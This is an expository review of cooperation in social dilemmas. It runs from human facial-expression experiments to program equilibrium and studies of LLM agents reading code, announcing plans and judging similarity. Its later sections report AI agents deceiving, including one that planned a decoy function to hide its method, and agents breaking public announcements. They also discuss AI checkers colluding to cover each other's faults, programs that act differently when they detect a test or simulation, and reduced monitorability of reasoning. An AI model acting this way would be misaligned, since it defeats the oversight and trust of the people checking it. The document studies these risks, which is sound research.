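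That favors translucency over the idea that people merely treat their own choice as a sign of what the other has done. But Morris and his colleagues attributed the result to an illusion of control, a vague sense that one can influence what hasn't happened yet. Timing could affect that sense even when nothing can leak to the other player. To rule this explanation out, an experimenter would also have to vary whether information could reach the other player, for example by letting some pairs see each other and keeping others apart. Translucent players should cooperate more when they can be seen, whereas an illusion of control gives no obvious reason for a difference.

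### Showing players each other's expressions

In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*, Oudah and Wooders (2026) varied whether players could see each other's emotions. They recruited 172 students at New York University Abu Dhabi to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs. Each pair played at least 30 rounds, and from then on the game had a 10 percent chance of ending after each round. Mutual cooperation paid 60 points each and mutual defection 20. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the other got nothing. These are the payoffs of the game with b = 3c, plus a constant.

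Software rated each player's expressions through a webcam. In one treatment, it also showed the player's strongest emotion to the other player on a simple cartoon face, or avatar, that looked neither male nor female. The avatar stayed neutral unless an emotion passed 60 percent of the maximum intensity, which filtered out faint smiles and frowns. Players in the other treatment saw no avatar, but they knew that the software was recording them too. The treatments therefore differed in whether the other player could see the expressions.

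Players cooperated more when they could see avatars. Over 5,160 decisions, seeing avatars multiplied the odds of cooperation by about 1.6 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.47). For a typical player in the regression, this raises the probability of cooperating from 67 to 76 percent.

Almost all of the gain in cooperation came after a defection. If a player or her partner had defected in the previous round, she was significantly more likely to cooperate when the players could see avatars. If either had cooperated, her cooperation rate didn't differ significantly between treatments. Oudah and Wooders conclude that expressions help people forgive. For instance, a player who looks sad after defecting may seem to regret it, so her partner gives her another chance.

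The size of the effect is less certain than the reported standard error suggests. Oudah and Wooders report a standard error of 0.07, which makes the coefficient of 0.47 highly significant. But their regression lists 86 players instead of 172, so it may have treated each player in one treatment as the same person as a player in the other. The model estimates that players differed widely in their general readiness to cooperate. With 86 people in each treatment, those differences alone imply a standard error of about 0.22. If partners' tendencies were closely correlated, the standard error would be about 0.31, and the coefficient would no longer be significant. One treatment also ran in May and June 2023 and the other in November, so something besides the avatars may have differed.

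### Forgiveness or early warning?

If players' expressions revealed that they planned to defect, partners who could see those expressions should have had some warning. Oudah and Wooders measured how much joy each player showed before the result of a round appeared. Without avatars, players showed less joy in rounds where their partner was about to defect, but with avatars, their joy stayed high until the defection.

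This is the opposite of what early warning would produce, but it is not conclusive. Joy only roughly indicates what someone expects, and nobody asked the players to predict their partner's move. Players without avatars may also have been stuck in runs of mutual defection, which would have made another defection easy to expect. Still, these results don't show that seeing a face helped anyone anticipate a betrayal.

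The regressions gave similar results. Without controls for other emotions or past moves, a partner's joy before the decision multiplied the odds of cooperation by about 1.2. A partner's cooperation in the previous round multiplied them by about 16. When Oudah and Wooders included past moves and all the emotions, neither player's joy significantly predicted cooperation. The coefficient for the avatar treatment fell to 0.14 and was not significant either.

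The avatars may still have been useful despite that drop. If they help a pair resume cooperating in one round, the partners' past moves will look better in the next, and a regression that controls for those moves will hide part of the avatars' effect. But the drop does mean that expressions added little to what players could infer from past moves.

Forgiveness is also different from deterrence. Here, players saw a completed defection and punished it less. If players had expected their partners to be this forgiving, they would have had less reason to avoid defecting.

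Forgiveness may be only part of the explanation, because players were also more cooperative after their own defections. With avatars, defectors showed less joy and more negative emotion, perhaps because they felt guilty when their partner could see them. Each player could both see and be seen by her partner, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being visible from the effect of seeing the partner's expressions. An experimenter could separate them by showing only one player's expressions. The visible player should cooperate more if being visible matters, and the watching player should cooperate more if seeing expressions makes people forgiving.

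### When expressions change expectations

De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, used a computer program as the partner so they could control its moves and facial expressions. They told 321 people that they were playing 20 rounds against another participant. A generous version of the program always cooperated after the participant had cooperated, and sometimes did so after the participant had defected. An extortionate version defected at first, never cooperated after a round in which only the participant had defected, and exploited cooperation often enough to come out ahead.

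Each version came with one of two sets of expressions. A cooperative face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the participant. A competitive face showed regret after mutual cooperation and joy after exploiting the participant. Both showed anger when the participant exploited them.

The program's strategy mattered far more than its face, but participants did cooperate more with the generous program when its face was cooperative. With the extortionate program, the face made no significant difference, and people rated its emotions as less genuine. However, the evidence that expressions matter more with a generous partner is not firm, because the standard test of that difference fell just short of significance.

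Expressions worked mainly by changing what people expected. The cooperative face raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points overall, and a little over half of that increase was associated with higher expectations that the program would cooperate. The program used the same strategy whichever face it displayed, so the expressions contained no evidence about its next move beyond what its previous moves revealed. People treated them as evidence anyway. An expression can therefore change β without helping anyone detect a plan.

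*Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* (Shore, Robertson and colleagues, 2023) studied real expressions in pairs who played ten rounds over a silent video link. The partner's last move again mattered most. A player's odds of defecting were about 2.6 times as high if her partner had just defected. Neither smiles nor the general pleasantness of the partner's face, as measured by software, predicted the player's next choice.

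After the game, players watched clips of themselves and rated on a 100-point scale how far they had suppressed or exaggerated their positive expressions. If a partner's rating was 10 points higher, the player's odds of defecting in the next round were about 17 percent lower. Players were also more likely to cooperate when they thought their partner was exaggerating positive expressions, or suppressing them less. Shore and colleagues had predicted that people would distrust expressions that looked controlled.

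Players may have read a deliberate smile as an apology or an offer of friendship. If so, mimics have less to fear from looking insincere than Frank's theory suggests. But the effects were small and came from several analyses of different measures. The players also made their ratings after they knew the outcome of the game. Because every pair could see each other throughout, the experiment can't show whether visibility itself increased cooperation.

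### Which part of the theory each experiment tests

The theory runs through a chain of belief in detection, actual detection and response, and each experiment bears on only part of it.

| Evidence | What it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lies and hidden disgust in *The illusion of transparency* | Belief in detection, compared with actual detection | Whether the belief makes people cooperate |
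| Watching eyes | Whether a cue of being watched changes behavior | Whether people fear a response from the other player |
| Shafir and Tversky | Belief in detection, indirectly, through whether the other player can still react | Whether people imagine a leak or only feel some influence |
| Oudah and Wooders | Response to visible expressions, mostly after a defection | Whether anyone detected a plan |
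| De Melo and Terada | Response to expressions chosen by the experimenters | Whether real expressions reveal plans |
| Shore and colleagues | Response to real expressions | Whether being visible changes behavior |

An experiment to test the whole chain would use a one-shot game in which players prepare a move and can revise it until a deadline. The experimenter would vary whether a player believes her partner can see her preparing, and whether he can still change his move afterwards. If she cooperates because she fears retaliation within the game, being seen should make her more cooperative only when he can still respond. If being seen has the same effect when his move is already fixed, she is probably worried about what he will think of her.

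## AI agents that read each other's code or plans

People have to infer each other's plans from faces, promises and past behavior. Programs are easier to inspect, because anyone with a copy of a program can in principle work out what it will do. Theorists have studied games in which players act through programs that read each other's code. More recently, experimenters have tested AI systems in similar games, where the systems write code, announce plans and reason in text.

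### A program that cooperates only with its copy

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's text before selecting a move. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, each gets b − c. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 0. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*. In *Program equilibrium*, Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard of the metagames).

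In a metagame, two people cannot each wait to see how the other will respond. Programs avoid this problem because each one reads the other's code, which exists before either makes a move.

### Punishment that needs no later decision

Tennenholtz extends the method to any game with a finite number of players and strategies. For each player, he finds the *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Everyone then submits the same program, which specifies the strategy each player should use if all the texts match and what the others should do to hold a player to her threat point if only her text differs.

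He proves that players can reach a set of payoffs in program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces those payoffs and each player gets at least her threat point. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*. They were first known for repeated games, where the punishment comes in later rounds, but this one holds for a game played once.

Automatic punishment can sustain an outcome that Halpern and Pass ruled out in their number game. Two players announce numbers, both receive the lower one, and the higher announcer gets an extra 0.5. A program can announce 2 to its copy and 1 to anything else. A player who submits a different program gets at most 1.5, so both players settle for 2. Halpern and Pass ruled this out because no rational player would announce 1. The program's owner would also prefer not to announce 1 once the other player had deviated, but she can't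 change her program after submitting it.

The folk theorem also allows unattractive outcomes. With b = 3 and c = 1, one player's program could always cooperate while the other's cooperated a third of the time. The first player would get 0 and the second about 2.67, and neither could gain by switching to another program. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

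All this depends on the submitted text being the program that runs. If an owner can replace her program after the other side has read it, she is like the chief executive who can change course alone, and the usual argument for defecting applies again.

Programs are one kind of *conditional commitment*, a promise whose content depends on what others have promised. *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, studies such commitments in general. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* describes the 2010 paper's result as a folk theorem for correlated play, in which players can coordinate their randomness. For example, two drivers at a crossing could use a shared coin toss to decide who waits, whereas with separate coins both might go.

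Businesses also make conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives legal contracts and promises to match a competitor's price as examples. Suppose two firms charge 100 and split a single sale, so each expects 50. A firm that cut its price to 99 would earn 99 if its rival did nothing, but only 49.50 if the rival's guarantee matched the cut. The guarantee automatically punishes price cuts, even though it looks like a favor to customers.

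### Exact copying breaks easily

Tennenholtz's program compares source text rather than behavior, so an extra space or a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

Suppose players use ten equally common versions of the program. Each player meets her own version a tenth of the time, so with b = 3 and c = 1 her expected payoff is 0.2 instead of 2. The program catches every defector, but its false-alarm probability is 90 percent. To cooperate reliably, strangers would have to agree on the program's exact text in advance.

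### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues, uses logical proof instead of comparing programs' texts. Its program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

When FairBot meets its copy, each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 resolves this apparent circularity. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy.

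1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P. So it is possible to prove, just from reading the code, that if P has a proof, then P is true.
2. According to Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.
3. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The same argument works when the two programs do not have the same source code, if it is applied to the statement that both cooperate. A defector cannot exploit FairBot as long as FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, because then there is no proof that the defector will cooperate.

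A real program can check proofs only up to some length. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell showed in 2022 that two copies of this limited version cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study the same version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026).

The outcome depends on which action requires the proof. A more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect, ends up in mutual defection with its copy. If there is a proof that the program defects against its copy, then it does defect, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists.

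Duclaux and colleagues also work out what happens when the trusting program meets the suspicious one. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so their searches for proofs either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, the suspicious program would have proved that the trusting one cooperates, yet the trusting one would defect, which is impossible if proofs are reliable. Both searches therefore fail, so the suspicious program defects and the trusting one cooperates.

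FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Bárász and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if it also proves that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it exploits unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators do. This second proof is harder to find, because proving that a proof-searching opponent would defect requires proving that its search would fail.

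The method remains mostly theoretical. Duclaux and colleagues note that searching every proof up to the limit is possible in principle but impractical, so they work out the programs' behavior mathematically rather than by running them.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also determine what another will do by running it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that has a small probability g (ε in the paper) of cooperating without running the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

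Suppose g is 5 percent and the program meets its copy. It cooperates at once 5 percent of the time. Otherwise it simulates the copy, which follows the same rule and may start another simulation. On average there are (1 − g)/g = 19 nested simulations, and the chance of reaching 100 is about 0.6 percent. Eventually one of them cooperates unconditionally. Each simulation above it copies that move, as does the original program, so the two players always cooperate.

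The table shows how the program does against various opponents when b = 3 and c = 1.

| Opponent | How often Oesterheld's program cooperates | Its payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperates half the time | 52.5% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Always defects | 5% | −0.05 | 0.15 |

An opponent who cooperates with probability q gets b with probability g + (1 − g)q and pays qc. Her expected payoff is

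gb + q[(1 − g)b − c],

so full cooperation is her best choice when (1 − g)b > c. This is Capraro and Halpern's condition, with β = 1 and α = 1 − g. It also matches the condition for cooperating in a repeated game, with 1 − g as the chance of another round. Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the "last round" takes place inside a simulation.

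The program does not depend on how its opponent is written, but it does require the opponent to behave the same way in simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could recognize a simulation would cooperate there and defect in the real game.

It also works poorly in larger groups. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains, a program with two opponents cooperates at once with probability g and otherwise starts two simulations, so each simulation leads to 2 − 2g more on average. With g at 5 percent, that is 1.9, and the number of simulations can grow without end. The program is sure to finish only if g is at least one half, but it would then cooperate with defectors at least half the time.

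### When programs see only part of each other

Companies rarely publish the full workings of their AI systems. A partner may be able to test a system, or may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general limit on what such partial information can achieve. If each player can always swap her program for one that takes whatever action she wants and looks the same to her opponent, the opponent cannot respond to the change, and only the equilibria of the original game remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

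If a partner sees a program's behavior only on a set of test cases, the program's owner can change how it behaves in all other cases. Tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

*Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, studies programs that see a single number measuring how similar they are. Suppose everyone's program cooperates if the score is high enough. The score is noisy, so it can make a program that follows the same rule look different, or a constant defector look similar. As with codes of conduct, following the rule is better than constant defection when

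(α − φ)b > (1 − φ)c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and a 10 percent false-alarm rate, the score must expose more than 40 percent of constant defectors.

A subtler cheat would submit a program that defects only slightly more often than the rule allows. If d is the extra probability of defection, she saves dc. To deter her, the score must lower the other program's chance of cooperating by more than dc/b. When b is three times c, every three percentage points of extra defection must lower that chance by more than one point. A score that measured only coding style would not deter her, because she could make her program defect more often without changing its style.

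Duclaux and colleagues used eight programs to simulate the effect of partial information in the game with b = 3 and c = 1. They varied how much the signal reduced a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity. They also varied the programs' caution, which is how likely it had to be that the opponent deserved cooperation before a program would cooperate.

| Caution | Information needed, signal based on behavior | Information needed, signal based on code |
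|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every simulated population settled on full cooperation once the signal reached the required level, and none did just below it. The figure for code-based signals is probably low partly because there were only eight programs to tell apart, so nobody could submit a defector written to resemble a cooperator.

Duclaux and colleagues are more worried than pleased by such cooperation. If developers use one AI system to check another, the two could cooperate by covering up each other's faults. A developer would then want to keep the systems below the threshold.

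### Paying to simulate another player

Vojtěch Kovařík, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) considers games in which one player can pay to simulate another. Simulation, like paid espionage, cannot produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Simulation can help where one person has to trust another. Suppose an investor may give money to a manager. If he is honest, each gains 5. If he cheats, he gains 15 and she loses 10. Without simulation, he would cheat, so she keeps her money and both get 0. Now suppose she can pay 1 to simulate him and learn exactly what he is about to do, so that she can keep her money if he would cheat. In one equilibrium, he is honest 90 percent of the time, and she simulates him two-thirds of the time and otherwise invests without simulating. The manager expects 5 whether he is honest or cheats, and the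 investor expects 3.5 whether she simulates or not, so both do better than they would without simulation.

Some cheating has to remain, because nobody would pay to check a manager who was always honest. The fee also has to be below about 3.3, or the investor would rather keep her money.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reports Kovařík and colleagues' finding that simulation can lead to cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also reduce welfare by making new threats possible. The chain store's price-war policy is such a threat, since it keeps a rival out only if he can learn of it beforehand.

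### Language models that read and write strategies

These theories assume that programs can understand or run each other. *Large language models*, AI systems that generate text and code, can try to understand another program by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated.

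OpenAI's o4-mini did best. It was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84 percent of the time when they had replaced nearly all the names with meaningless strings. If its mistakes were equally common for both kinds of strategy, 84 percent would make α − φ about 0.68. The figure for people judging each other in the six conversation experiments combined was at most 0.19, but the strategies o4-mini read were not written to deceive a reader.

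Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's current code, and each agent rewrote its program nine times, each time after seeing the previous version of the other agent's program. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive when it helped.

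The deceptive agents did not score much better than their opponents. The agents' programs relied most on reading each other's code in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents turned to simple variants of tit for tat. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist. In a more complicated game, where agents collected coins on a grid, those told only to maximize their score took over.

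One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to hide its real method behind a harmless-looking decoy function. The program it submitted kept the method but left out the decoy. A more careful agent might have included the decoy and fooled a reader.

In another experiment, pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, they did so again 305 times out of 306. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner take this as evidence that language models can cooperate based on similarity, without an exact match. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit for tat, which would produce the same pattern without any code reading. A one-shot game would separate the two explanations.

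### Models that are told they are similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

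| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Jumps to 100% at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Climbs over several levels, reaching 100% in the same range |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Goes from 0 to 100%, also in this range |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when the score is 80%, then falls to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Stays at 0 |
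| GPT-4o | Mixed at every level, rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the jumps. Some models treated the score, s, as the chance that the other player would make the same choice as they did, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth sb − c and defecting is worth 0, so a model should cooperate when sb > c. This is the condition for translucent players, with s in place of α. A few models assumed instead that the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, so it might cooperate with a defector. Cooperating is then better only when (2s − 1)b > c. If b is twice c, the threshold is 50 percent under the first assumption and 75 percent under the second.

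In both calculations, the models treat their own choice as evidence about the other player's, as in the replica argument, without anyone noticing a plan. But GPT 5.4 mini tended to reject that reasoning. When the models did cooperate, they usually argued that cooperating was best for themselves and seldom mentioned the total payoff.

The score's accuracy hardly affected cooperation. Cooperation changed little with the kind of test used to produce the score, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Like pictures of watching eyes, the score could change behavior without revealing anything about the other player.

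Kundu and colleagues also let models judge similarity for themselves by reading each other's answers to test questions and the reasoning behind them. Cooperation became more consistent, but the models systematically rated each other as highly similar. A judge that rates almost every model as similar raises few false alarms but also detects few selfish programs, which could easily exploit it.

### Do stated plans predict what a model does?

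Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separated what models plan, announce and do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and chose an action after seeing everyone's announcements. Each group discussed here used a single model.

How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game:

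- GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 percent in a game where the reward depended on the group's lowest effort, and 96.7 percent in the *diner's dilemma*, where five people split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering something expensive.
- Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in the lowest-effort game and 61.9 percent in one where someone had to volunteer to bear a cost for the group.
- Llama-4-Maverick broke 10.2 percent in a fishing game with a limited stock, and 98.6 percent in a game about going to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is less than half full.

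Agents that broke their announcements were not always defecting. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, while Llama agents did the opposite. The Llama agents therefore cooperated almost all the time and earned an average of 2.99 each, compared with 2 for the GPT-5.2 agents. In both groups, a partner could nearly always have predicted an agent's order by assuming the opposite of its announcement. This would not work in a group that mixed the two models.

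Private plans usually predicted what agents did much better. In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, their plans had described the break more than 90 percent of the time. But when GPT-5.2 agents broke an announcement in the volunteering game, their plans had described the break only 4.5 percent of the time. These figures resemble detection rates. Judging the plans as a warning signal would also require the false-alarm rate, which is how often the plan described a break when the agent then kept its announcement.

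The plans were also private. An agent that expected its partners to read its plan would have a reason to write a misleading one, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agent intended to do with its code. Shi and colleagues caution that even a private plan is text the model generates and may not reflect the process that produces the model's action.

The point at which intent becomes detectable also matters. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, through a repeated prisoner's dilemma and estimates its probability of defecting after each sentence of its reasoning. In one round against an opponent who always cooperated, that probability rose sharply only after the model had identified what kind of opponent it faced. A partner who read only the opening sentences would have had little warning.

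Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful as models change. In "Safety overview: GPT‑6 Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for that model, meaning its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behavior.
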